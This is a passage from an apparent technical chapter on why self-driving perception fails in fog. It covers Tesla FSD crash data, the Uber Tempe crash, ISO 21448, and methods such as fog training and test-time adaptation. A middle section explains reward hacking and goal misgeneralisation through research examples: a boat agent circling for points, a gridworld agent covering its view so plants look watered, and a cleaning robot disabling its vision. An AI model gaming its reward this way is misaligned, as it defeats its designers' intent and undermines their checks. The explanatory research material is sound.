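Nine crashes among millions of cars sounds like very few, but the risk in poor visibility depends on how far FSD drove in poor visibility. Suppose FSD covered a billion miles during the period when the nine crashes happened:

| Share of miles in poor visibility | Miles in poor visibility | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100,000 | about 11,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | about 111,000 |
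| 1% | 10 million | about 1.1 million |

The estimated risk varies a hundredfold depending on an assumption that nobody outside Tesla can check. Even the correct row would not show whether FSD was worse than a human driver, because people also crash more in fog. Comparing the two would require the human crash rate in equally bad conditions.

Tesla publishes crash figures for Full Self-Driving (FSD) as a whole. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between crashes serious enough to set off an airbag, compared with Tesla's estimate of 699,000 miles for the average US driver and about 2.1 million miles for Teslas driven manually with safety features such as emergency braking switched on. FSD's advantage is roughly sevenfold over the average driver but only about 2.5-fold over the manually driven Teslas. In a 2026 letter,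 Senator Markey's office called the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading.

FSD's average crash rate over all conditions can't show how well it handles fog. If 0.1% of its miles were in fog and it crashed there at 50 times its usual rate, its overall rate would rise by only about 5%. Drivers may also switch FSD off in bad weather, which removes some of the hardest miles from its record. When they leave it on and take over just in time, a camera failure doesn't cause a crash and so doesn't affect the crash rate.

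The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not identify and analyse crashes uniformly because of limits in its data and labelling, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Outsiders have even less information. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two reports to NHTSA in which Tesla had blacked out the account of the crash and the software version.

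Tesla's answers to NHTSA's July letter should fill some of these gaps. The letter covers any crash in poor visibility in which FSD was on at some point in the 15 seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if FSD switched off just before it. NHTSA also asked for Tesla's mileage by month, vehicle model and driving mode, but not by visibility, so even complete answers would leave the crash rate in fog unknown.

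## How does this differ from a misspecified objective?

A detector that misses a pedestrian in fog fails at the task its designers set. A system with a misspecified objective succeeds at its task, but its training goal or reward gives a high score to behaviour its designers do not want. The two problems need different remedies, because further training can improve a detector in fog but tends to make a wrongly rewarded system better at the unwanted behaviour.

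### Specification, robustness and assurance

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts machine-learning accidents into three groups by what went wrong in the design. In the first, the designer chose the wrong objective, and maximising it would cause harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. In the second, the designer could recognise good behaviour but could not check for it often enough. In the third, the objective was correct, but there was too little training data, the data were badly chosen, or the model was too simple. The paper puts distribution shift in the third group.

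"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot earns a reward for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none. Fog can also keep a detector trained in clear air from finding objects, but this raises the detector's loss, whereas disabling its vision would raise the robot's reward.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defines the difference using small games on a grid, each with two scoring functions. The agent, the program that learns to play, receives a reward $R$. A second function, $R^*$, which the agent never observes, measures what the researchers want. If $R = R^*$ and the agent still does badly, it has a robustness problem. If the two functions differ, it has a specification problem. In one of the robustness games, the agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and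 the researchers then move the bridge by one cell. An agent that walks into the lava fails by both measures, as does a detector that misses a pedestrian in fog.

In 2018, Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind added a third category, assurance, to specification and robustness. *Safe Machine Learning*, an ICLR workshop outline, uses their scheme. Specification means defining the system's purpose, robustness means designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling what it does. A car that misses a vehicle in fog has a robustness problem, and its failure to warn the driver is mostly an assurance problem. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns both.

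### A boat that scored well without finishing

The standard example of a misspecified objective is an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race, but the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average, despite repeatedly catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

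DeepMind (2020) explains this as a side effect of reward shaping, which means giving some reward on the way to a goal to make learning easier. Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most unless it is "potential-based". In the simplest potential-based scheme, every position $s$ has a value $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered along the course, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Around a closed loop, the gains and losses cancel:

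$$\big(\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots+\big(\Phi(s_0)-\Phi(s_n)\big)=0$$

A boat would score nothing by circling under this scheme. In CoastRunners, the targets reappeared and hitting them again added points, so every circuit of the lagoon raised the score.

### Three questions to ask of a failure

| Question | Detector in fog | Boat racer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the designers' own loss or reward count the behaviour as an error? | Yes, the label says a pedestrian is there | No, the score is higher than a human player's |
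| Does the failure vanish when the input is clear? | Yes, for most objects | No, nothing was obscuring the game |
| What does more training in the failing condition do? | Reduces the failure, down to the irreducible error | Makes the boat better at circling |

Designers of classifiers usually get the loss right because the task is easy to describe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of choosing the image tiles that contain a traffic light. But the loss also depends on the labels. If annotators mark only the pedestrians they can see in fog, but the designers want the car to stop for hidden ones too, the designers have misspecified the objective. More training on such labels would make the detector more confident that the road is empty.

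In FogDrive, the same detector did far better on the same scenes without fog, which directly answers the question about clear input. Only the retraining test can show how much of that difference is due to lost information.

The question can mislead when a system controls its own input. In another of the grid games, an agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered. It can put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered. Removing the bucket would give the agent a clear view of the dry plants, but it would soon put the bucket back on because that earns more reward.

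Here, "more training" means training on the designers' own loss in the condition where the system fails. Training in other conditions can make a robustness failure worse. Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network, for example, did worse in artificial fog, although its objective was correct. In FogDrive, training on dense fog recovered most of the lost score. More training on the boat's reward doesn't stop it from circling, because circling earns more than the agent could get by completing the course normally.

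### Competence at the wrong task

Distribution shift can also cause a failure that resembles the boat's, even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills under a shift but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

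To find out what the agent was pursuing, the team let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept moving right all 114 times it got there, so its goal was closer to "go right" than to "reach the wall".

Missing the coin counts as a failure under CoinRun's reward, just as missing a pedestrian does under a detector's loss. Training in the new condition also reduces the failure, and placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels reduced it greatly. Goal misgeneralisation is therefore a robustness problem under Leike and colleagues' definition. It differs from the failure in fog because the coin was in plain view, so a clearer image would not have helped.

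*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both a wrong goal and a loss of competence in the same agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

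The flipped view is the closer parallel to fog because the agent could no longer act usefully on what it observed. But flipping an image only makes it unfamiliar, while dense fog also removes information.

Langosco and colleagues measured the difference by calculating how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal and if it had no goal. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old position had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

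Improving a system can also affect the two failures differently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model that predicts the effects of its actions. A better model would probably reduce failures of competence. But if the agent also misjudges which outcomes are good, better planning could take it further towards the wrong ones.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that competence and goals are hard to separate in classifiers. Shah and colleagues provisionally call a model capable of a task if a little tuning lets it do the task well. A detector in moderate fog might pass that test, since tuning on a few hundred foggy photographs greatly improved DeepLabv3+. However, Shah and colleagues also look for another task that the model does almost perfectly. A network that classified animals by fur texture might qualify in clear air,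 where it would sort textures competently. In fog the texture fades, so the network would sort textures badly too.

A whole car is harder to judge, because it can keep steering smoothly after its detector has lost the vehicle ahead. The car cannot avoid what it has not detected, so this is a failure of competence, even though it may look like competent driving towards a collision. Langosco and colleagues consider such failures potentially less dangerous than goal misgeneralisation, because incompetence leads only to accidents. Their view is reasonable for an agent stuck in a maze, but it is less reassuring when the accident would involve a car travelling at 100 km/h.

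### The Uber crash in Tempe

When a car crashes in the dark, the main fault may lie outside its sensors. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. She became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US safety board NTSB, shows that the car's radar and lidar, which work in the dark, detected her 5.6 and 5.2 seconds before impact. At the first detection, the car was about 110 m away, travelling at 71 km/h. It could have stopped in a little over 40 m, even within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking.

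The sensors detected the woman, but the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the category changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the next lane. The NTSB attributes these errors to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

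The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the pedestrian already required harder braking than the design allowed. It then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software was designed to issue an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the collision. The operator, whose job was to intervene, had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

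The three questions have mixed answers here, partly because engineers wrote many of the rules by hand and no single reward produced them. Classifying a pedestrian as a vehicle is an error by any classifier's labels, but the system was following its design when it discarded her earlier positions and delayed braking. Daylight might have helped the cameras classify her, but it would not have changed those rules.

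According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own claim, but the timing is plausible because the sensors had detected her earlier than that. Better software could therefore have prevented the crash, but it could not have detected her if fog had hidden her from every sensor.

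### Rare fog and the average loss

The usual training objective is arguably itself misspecified, because thick fog at 0.01% of the data hardly affects an average. Designers who care about crashes in fog perhaps shouldn't have used an average.

The best reply is that the loss still penalizes every miss in fog, however small the weight, and never rewards one. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier with the lowest average loss would be right whenever the image contained enough information to determine the answer, in fog as well as in clear air. The objective therefore passes Amodei and colleagues' test of perfect learning and unlimited data, whereas the boat's reward fails it because a perfect learner would still circle.

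This reply is weaker when a model cannot do well in both conditions. Suppose engineers have to choose between two detectors:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in clear air | 2.00% | 2.02% |
| Error in thick fog | 100% | 10% |
| Average error, with 0.01% fog | 2.010% | 2.021% |
| Errors per million images, clear air | 19,998 | 20,198 |
| Errors per million images, fog | 100 | 10 |

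A does better on average, and more data with the same share of fog would not change that. Amodei and colleagues describe other criteria, developed for agents that explore dangerous environments, such as optimising the worst case or keeping the probability of a very bad result low. B does better if each detector is judged by its worst condition. But B makes 90 fewer errors in fog and 200 more in clear air, so the better choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

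Where improving accuracy on foggy images reduces accuracy on clear ones, the choice to optimize an average is part of the specification, and it can be wrong. Large networks can often fit both kinds of image, so for them the shortage of foggy examples is probably the bigger problem.

### The costs behind a threshold

A confidence threshold also implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues' rule sets the threshold at $1/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. The same rule can be used to work out $\lambda$ from a threshold. Vassilev and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 for stop signs, which for a well-calibrated detector gives $\lambda = 1/3$ and so treats a false alarm as three times as bad as a miss.

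Few designers would accept that ratio for pedestrians. If a detector gives a pedestrian in fog a probability of 60% and the threshold discards the detection, the failure looks more like a wrong weighting of missed pedestrians against false alarms than a lack of robustness. The same concern applies to Uber's one-second delay and to Tesla's decision to remove the chime from an alert.

Fog limits which combinations of misses and false alarms are possible, and the threshold only selects one of them. For the invented contrast detector from the earlier examples, a suitable threshold leaves almost no errors at 20 m in dense fog. At 50 m, finding even 90% of objects would cause false alarms in 61% of empty patches, and no reasonable weighting of misses against false alarms makes that a good detector.

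The distinction therefore still applies to what the detector can do, but investigators may not be able to tell from a single missed object or late alert which problem caused it. They need to know how the detector would have performed at other thresholds and why the designers chose the one they did.

### Many models that fit the same data

A more basic difficulty is that many models can fit the same training data equally well but behave differently under a distribution shift (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). The network's built-in tendencies and chance, such as its random starting values, determine which of these models training produces.

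One experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how this happens. They gave Gopher, a large language model, ten example dialogues in which the computer asked the user for the exactly two unknown values in a sum and then gave the answer. The examples fit the rule "ask for whatever is missing", but they also fit "always ask at least one question". When the team gave the model sums with nothing missing, such as 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?"

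Similarly, clear-weather images don't determine how a network will behave in fog. A network that relies on fine texture and one that relies on outlines may do equally well on clear images but differ in fog. One could argue that the designers therefore never specified the behaviour in fog, and that it makes little sense to call the objective correct.

The classifier's problem lies in its training examples rather than its loss function. Given a labelled foggy image, the loss function already ranks the two networks in the order the designers want, but the designers lack the examples needed for training to select the better one. For the boat, more examples scored by the same reward would only favour circling more strongly.

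Part of the objection is right, because designers tell a system what to do through their choice of training examples as well as through the loss function. If they leave fog out of the training data but still let the car drive in fog, they have given it incomplete instructions, however good the loss function is.

### Specification and performance in ISO 21448

The car industry's standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 divides the causes into insufficiencies of specification, where the requirements are wrong or incomplete, and performance insufficiencies, where a part of the system cannot do its job well enough. These weaknesses become hazards under particular circumstances, called triggering conditions, which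 can include fog.

The cases in this chapter would fall roughly as follows:

| Problem | Category |
|---|---|
| A lidar stops working because of an electrical fault | Fault, under ISO 26262 |
| A working camera and detector cannot find a car 50 m ahead in fog | Performance insufficiency |
| The design allows the car to drive at 100 km/h in that fog | Insufficiency of specification |
| The design makes no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk | Insufficiency of specification |

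"Specification" is broader here than in Amodei and colleagues' scheme. It covers everything the designers require of the car and its parts, including where and when the car may drive, as well as the loss or reward used in training. The loss function can therefore be correct while the specification is insufficient, and a single crash in fog can involve both categories.

The categories also depend on each other. Suppose a detector finds stationary cars only up to 30 m away in fog. On a dry road, with a reaction time of one second, a car needs 13 m to stop from 30 km/h and 81 m from 100 km/h. The detector is therefore good enough if the car slows to 30 km/h in fog, but much too poor if it continues at 100 km/h.

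## Can training or adaptation make a classifier reliable in fog?

Training on fog recovers much of the accuracy that a clear-weather detector loses, as the retraining tests showed. But those tests used fog of known density and plenty of labelled images, and engineers seldom have either. They can instead simulate fog, vary the training images in more general ways, train on unlabelled foggy images, or let the model adapt while the car is driving.

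### Adding fog to clear photographs

In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) made Foggy Cityscapes by adding synthetic fog to Cityscapes photographs whose pixels people had already labelled. Calculating the fog requires the distance to whatever each pixel shows, which they estimated from pairs of photographs taken side by side. Those estimates had errors and large holes, so they divided each photograph into small regions of similar colour, treated each region as a flat surface, and filled the gaps using nearby regions that looked alike. The foggy version of a photograph keeps the labels of the clear one, so nobody has to label a street partly hidden by fog.

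Training on artificial fog improved the scores of two networks on 101 labelled photographs of real foggy roads. The first network, trained on clear Cityscapes images, scored 34.9 mean intersection over union (mIoU), and further training on 498 artificially foggy images raised its score to 37.8. The same images raised the score of RefineNet, a newer network, from 44.3 to 46.3. Adding 20,000 artificially foggy images without detailed human labels raised it to 49.7. For these images, a network labelled the clear version of each photograph, and RefineNet learned to give the same labels to the foggy version.

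In a test of object detection, training on light artificial fog raised the score for cars from 30.5 to 35.3 but left the score for people at 10.3. Only 33 photographs had labels detailed enough for this test, so a small improvement for people could have gone unnoticed.

In artificial fog, each network stayed accurate in fog lighter than its training fog and got worse in denser fog. Training on denser artificial fog does not always help with real fog, though. Sakaridis, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data*, labelled 16 photographs of dense fog around Zurich. RefineNet scored 32.0 on them after training on clear images, 33.9 after further training on artificial fog with 600 m visibility, and 30.2 with 300 m visibility. The denser fog should have been the closer match, but it left the network worse than training on clear images alone. The team attributes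 this to a gap between artificial and real fog that widens as the fog thickens. On a second set of 21 densely foggy photographs, both densities raised the score by about two points, so the harm may be peculiar to the 16 from Zurich.

### One fog density or several?

Panwar and colleagues compared training on one fog density with training on a mixture. They used two detectors that place 3D boxes around vehicles, TransFusion-L, which uses only lidar, and BEVFusion, which combines lidar with cameras. They trained each detector on 20% of FogDrive's training scenes in light fog, on 20% in dense fog, on a small mixture (8% at each of three densities) and on a large mixture (20% at each). The scores are mean average precision (mAP).

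| Trained on | Lidar only, light fog | Lidar only, medium | Lidar only, dense | Lidar and cameras, light fog | Lidar and cameras, medium | Lidar and cameras, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.913 | 0.888 | 0.755 | 0.879 | 0.843 | 0.761 |
| Dense fog | 0.896 | 0.845 | 0.764 | 0.854 | 0.832 | 0.776 |
| Small mixture | 0.928 | 0.874 | 0.783 | 0.893 | 0.865 | 0.750 |
| Large mixture | 0.916 | 0.892 | 0.758 | 0.908 | 0.857 | 0.724 |

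A mixture of fog densities has the best score in five of the six columns. In two of those, the best score came from the large mixture, which had three times as many scenes as either single density. The small mixture, which had only slightly more scenes than either single density, beat both in four columns. Mixing is probably the better default, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears because the large mixture's extra scenes may explain some of its advantage.

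The exception is dense fog with lidar and cameras, where training on dense fog alone did best. Panwar and colleagues suggest that matching the condition exactly helps when the fog leaves few lidar points. But the lidar-only detector had equally few points, and it did best with the small mixture. Chance may be a better explanation, since most of the gaps between scores are only one to three points and the table has a single score for each combination. For each score, the team also picked the stage of training that did best on that test set. One row can therefore combine scores from several versions of a detector, while a car driving through changing fog would have to use one version.

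Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, recommend the opposite approach, a separate model for each density. They added artificial fog to photographs from Waymo's cars and trained five copies of the detector YOLOv12m, one on clear images and one on each of four densities. Their main result is that recall, the share of objects found, rose from 0.076 to 0.232 in very heavy fog. The full results put that gain in a different light:

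| Trained on | Recall in clear air | Recall in very heavy fog | mAP in very heavy fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.363 | 0.076 | 0.141 |
| Light fog (100 m visibility) | 0.346 | 0.225 | 0.267 |
| Moderate fog (50 m) | 0.307 | 0.242 | 0.293 |
| Heavy fog (33 m) | 0.283 | 0.254 | 0.295 |
| Very heavy fog (25 m) | 0.224 | 0.232 | 0.265 |

The 0.076 figure is for the model trained on clear images, and any fog training roughly tripled it. The model trained for very heavy fog ranked third in recall and fourth in mAP when tested in very heavy fog. Chaar and Weidl did not train a model on mixed densities, so their results don't conflict with FogDrive's. Their results support training on fog but give little support for matching its density exactly, and they themselves suggest that three models, for clear air, light fog and moderate fog, might be enough.

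The labels may explain why the specialist did poorly. They include objects up to 100 m away, but at 25 m visibility an object 50 m away keeps only 0.25% of its contrast, which rounding pixel values usually erases. A detector trained on such images has to learn from many labels for objects that the images don't show.

Using separate models also requires a way to choose between them. Software can rank photographs by fog density fairly well. The Zurich study trained a network on artificial fog to estimate density, and its ranking agreed with people's judgements for 89% of pairs of photographs, excluding pairs with similar density. When the density is in doubt, the moderate-fog model is the safer choice, because using it in clear air lowers recall from 0.363 to 0.307, while using the clear-air model in very heavy fog lowers it from 0.242 to 0.076.

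### Varying the training images in general ways

Training on simulated fog helps a classifier in fog, but a car will also meet conditions that its designers did not think to simulate. Augmentation alters training images at random so that a network learns to ignore the alterations. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed one such method, AugMix, in 2019. It makes several copies of each photograph, applies a random chain of simple changes to each copy, such as shifting it sideways or inverting its brightest pixels, and blends the copies with the original. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the distortions used in the ImageNet-C benchmark so that it would remain a fair test.

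Mintun and colleagues suspected that leaving the exact test distortions out of training was not enough, because some augmentations closely resemble distortions they are not meant to copy. They designed 30 new distortions and kept the 10 least similar to ImageNet-C's, as measured with a trained network. They set the strengths so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 performed about as well on the new set as on the old one.

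| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new distortions | Share of the improvement that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Style transfer | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |

The augmentation schemes AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on a set of unfamiliar distortions Patch Gaussian is hardly better than ordinary training, while AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage. The new set is not simply harder, because five networks whose robustness came from other sources, such as more training data, showed no consistent drop. Breadth seems to make the difference, since a scheme that produces many kinds of change is more likely to produce something resembling a new distortion.

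Even the averages depend on which distortions are in the set. Without two of the ten, Patch Gaussian's average error would be 57.2% and ordinary training's would be 57.4%.

AugMix's basic changes don't depend on distance, so none of them hides far objects while leaving near ones clear. Kar and colleagues found that earlier gains shrank when distortions followed the scene's depth, which also suggests that depth matters. A narrow augmentation can make a classifier worse, as training with noise did in Yin and colleagues' artificial fog. Broad augmentation is therefore a sensible precaution against unknown conditions, but it is a poor substitute for training with fog when engineers already expect fog.

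### Learning from unlabelled foggy images

Recording foggy roads is much cheaper than labelling the recordings, so unsupervised domain adaptation uses labelled images from one condition, such as clear weather, and unlabelled images from another, such as fog. Most current methods for labelling pixels use two copies of a network, a teacher and a student. The teacher labels the foggy images, and the student trains on these "pseudo-labels" together with the human labels for clear images. After each training step, the teacher's parameters move a small part of the way, typically 0.1%, towards the student's. This averages out some of the student's random errors.

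The Zurich study used an early form of this idea after training on dense artificial fog had failed. A network trained on light artificial fog labelled 1,556 real photographs of light fog, which it was likely to label correctly. It then trained on those photographs together with dense artificial fog, so its training images included both the uneven structure of natural fog and the density of the artificial fog. It scored 37.9 on the 16 photographs of dense fog, compared with 32.0 for the clear-weather network and 31.2 for one trained on the same dense artificial fog without real images.

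Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, adapted a network trained on 2,975 labelled Cityscapes images to ACDC's fog, rain, snow and night scenes, using 1,600 ACDC images without their labels. Their method copies patches of road, sky or another background category that a teacher network labels confidently and pastes them over uncertain patches of the same category in the same image. A student network is trained to give the altered image the original labels, so it learns to label wet, snowy or hazy road as road.

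The network scored 75.7 mIoU on ACDC's test images, 1.9 points above the best earlier method of this kind. MIC, the 2023 method it builds on, scored 70.4. Most of the improvement over MIC came from starting with DINOv3, a newer network pretrained on a huge collection of web images. The pasting added only 1.3 to 2.0 points.

That is about level with HRNet-W48, which was trained with ACDC's labels, and below the 77.6 that REIN reached without training on any ACDC images. These networks differ in size and pretraining, so we can't rank the methods by these scores, but the results suggest that a strong pretrained network can now matter more than adaptation.

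Pseudo-labels fail where the teacher is wrong. If it labels a hazy building as sky, the student learns to do the same, and the teacher then moves towards the student. Giving less weight to uncertain labels helps only if the wrong labels tend to be uncertain. Li and colleagues found that their gains came mainly from fog and snow, and they suspect that the method is less effective on very dark nights, when sky and trees are hard to tell apart. The method also scored lower than the previous best method on sky (77.4 against 95.6) and road (90.2 against 94.5), which its average doesn't show.

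When fog changes the relation between image and label, unlabelled images can't reveal the new relation. They can show that plain grey patches have become common, but not how often such a patch hides a pedestrian.

### Adapting while driving

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model during use, from the unlabelled images it receives. The simplest version recalculates the batch-normalisation averages, as in Schneider and colleagues' experiments. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went a step further and trained the network on its own predictions. Their aim was to reduce the entropy of the predictions,

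$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the confidence in category $k$. Entropy is high when a network hesitates and zero when it puts all its confidence in one answer. With two categories, a split of 60% to 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and a split of 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.33. For each batch of images, Tent does the following:

1. It recalculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of every feature from the batch.
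2. The network makes its predictions, which are also the answers it gives in use.
3. Tent works out how the average entropy of those predictions would change with each layer's scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$.
4. It changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy, which affects the next batch.

Tent makes a network more confident by adjusting only the scales and shifts in its normalization layers, which make up less than 1% of its parameters. The reasoning is that confident answers are usually right, so a change that increases confidence should usually increase accuracy too. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 had an error of 44.0% with Tent, compared with 49.9% with only the normalization averages recalculated.

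Tent failed when the network misclassified most images before adaptation. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised the error rate to 79.8%. A method that also used the labelled handwritten digits during adaptation lowered the error rate to 38.7%.

### How a wrong answer reinforces itself

The mathematics of two categories shows what goes wrong. Let $z$ be the score for "pedestrian" minus the score for "empty road", and let $p$ be the resulting confidence in "pedestrian". Then

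$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p\,(1-p)$$

Tent lowers the entropy by raising $z$ when it is positive and lowering it when it is negative. The formula doesn't include the correct label. If a pedestrian is on the road but the network gives that a probability of 40%, $z$ is negative, and the update increases the network's confidence that the road is empty.

The push is largest when the network's confidence in its answer is about 82%, and an answer with 85% confidence pushes more than four times as hard as one with 55%. A fairly confident mistake can therefore outweigh several correct answers with low confidence. All images share the same scales and shifts, so the mistake also affects images that the network had classified correctly. If fog makes most patches look empty, the updates can continue until the network classifies every image as "empty road", with an entropy of zero.

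*ZeroSiam* (2025) identifies this drift towards one dominant category as a shortcut to minimising entropy. Another is to scale up all the scores, which lowers the entropy without changing any answers and makes the confidence less trustworthy. The paper reports that collapse is more likely when the original network is weak or the conditions are hard, and these are the cases where a car would most need adaptation.

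### Long and changing streams

A car's classifier may adapt for hours as fog gives way to sun and then to darkness. In *RDumb++*, Mishra (2026) tested adaptation on streams of a million images in which the type and strength of distortion kept changing. He says that Tent and a more selective successor, EATA, collapse early on such streams, but he gives no scores for them. The methods he compares reset the network to its original parameters before the damage accumulates.

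| ResNet-50's accuracy | Fastest changes | Slowest changes | Average over three speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 15.8% | 17.5% | 16.8% |
| Reset at fixed intervals | 37.4% | 44.7% | 41.6% |
| Reset when entropy jumps | 43.1% | 45.2% | 44.2% |

The last method keeps a running average of the entropy and resets the network when a new value is more than 2.5 standard deviations from that average. It helps most when conditions change quickly, because a fixed schedule then often resets too late. Mishra also tried thresholds of 2 and 3, which gave accuracies of 43.5% and 42.8%, so part of the method's advantage over fixed resets depends on choosing the threshold well. Resetting prevents collapse but doesn't make the network reliable, since even the best version was wrong more than half the time.

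Some tests find no collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran Tent, EATA and recalculated averages through 256 batches of small images with six strong distortions in turn, and none of the three declined. Tent improved from 74.4% to 76.4% when the same noise returned. This is compatible with the collapse seen in other tests, since the run may have been too short to show one. With batches of 128, which Tent's designers used for images of this size, the stream would be about 33,000 images long, and Mishra warns that methods that look stable over short runs often fail over a million steps. The network was also right about three-quarters of the time under that noise, so most of its updates were probably in the right direction.

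Adaptation is harder still in cars, because they need an answer for each frame as it arrives. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026) reports that adapting to one image at a time is especially prone to drift. In its tests, SAR and the fixed-interval resets, both designed for stability, were unreliable much of the time and occasionally collapsed.

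SAR ignores images whose predictions have high entropy and favours parameter settings where small changes don't raise the entropy much. Filtering by entropy removes uncertain predictions but not confident mistakes. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR with a penalty that keeps the network's internal features from becoming too alike. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) lists many such fixes to entropy minimisation, including one that replaces entropy with a different measure.

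### A detector that adapts in fog

Most of these tests use photographs of single objects. *FogTTA* (Abedi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted a street-scene detector to Foggy Cityscapes one image at a time. It used a teacher model and a student model instead of minimizing entropy. The teacher detects objects in a lightly altered image and keeps those with a confidence of at least 0.3, and the student is trained to detect the same objects in a heavily altered version. The training loss gives less weight to uncertain boxes.

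Without adaptation, the detector, RF-DETR from 2025, scored 56.1 mAP in the fog. Adaptation raised this to 57.6, about a third of the gain from training on labelled foggy images, which raised it to 60.8. For detecting people, the three scores were 52.7, 53.8 and 57.1. The choice of detector made a much bigger difference. Even unadapted, RF-DETR beat every older adapted detector in the comparison, the best of which scored 45.5.

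This was also an easy test of stability, because the detector processed each training image once, all with the same kind of artificial fog, and never had to handle clear images again. An object that the teacher misses gets no pseudo-label, so the student may learn to treat it as background. The method is therefore better suited to refining detections the model already makes than to finding pedestrians it misses.

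### What each method needs to know in advance

| Method | What engineers need before the car meets fog | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Training on fog | Labelled scenes and a realistic simulation, or labelled foggy images, covering the likely densities | Fog denser than the training fog, or unlike the simulation |
| Broad augmentation | Nothing about fog | Conditions that look unlike any of the augmentations |
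| Adaptation from unlabelled images | A collection of images from the new condition | Images that the teacher labels wrongly with confidence |
| Test-time adaptation | Nothing about fog, but a model that is already mostly right in it | Long or changing streams, and single frames |

Because fog is foreseeable, it makes sense to train the classifier on a range of fog densities beforehand. Test-time adaptation requires the least preparation, but it can make a working model worse during a journey, so it needs a way to reset the model and a separate check on the model's accuracy.

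All four methods depend on what the sensor has recorded, so none can help a classifier recognize a car 60 m away if the lidar receives no echo from it. In FogDrive's densest fog, the lidar returned almost nothing from beyond 36 m, so Panwar and colleagues limited their 3D test to 40 m. Both detectors scored lower in dense fog when trained on the large mixture than on the small one, even though the large mixture had more than twice as many scenes.

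## When do extra sensors or operating limits help?

Training can't help when a sensor never recorded an object. In that case, designers can add a sensor that does record it, or restrict how and where the car drives so that a short sensing range is enough.

### Two sensors that miss the same objects

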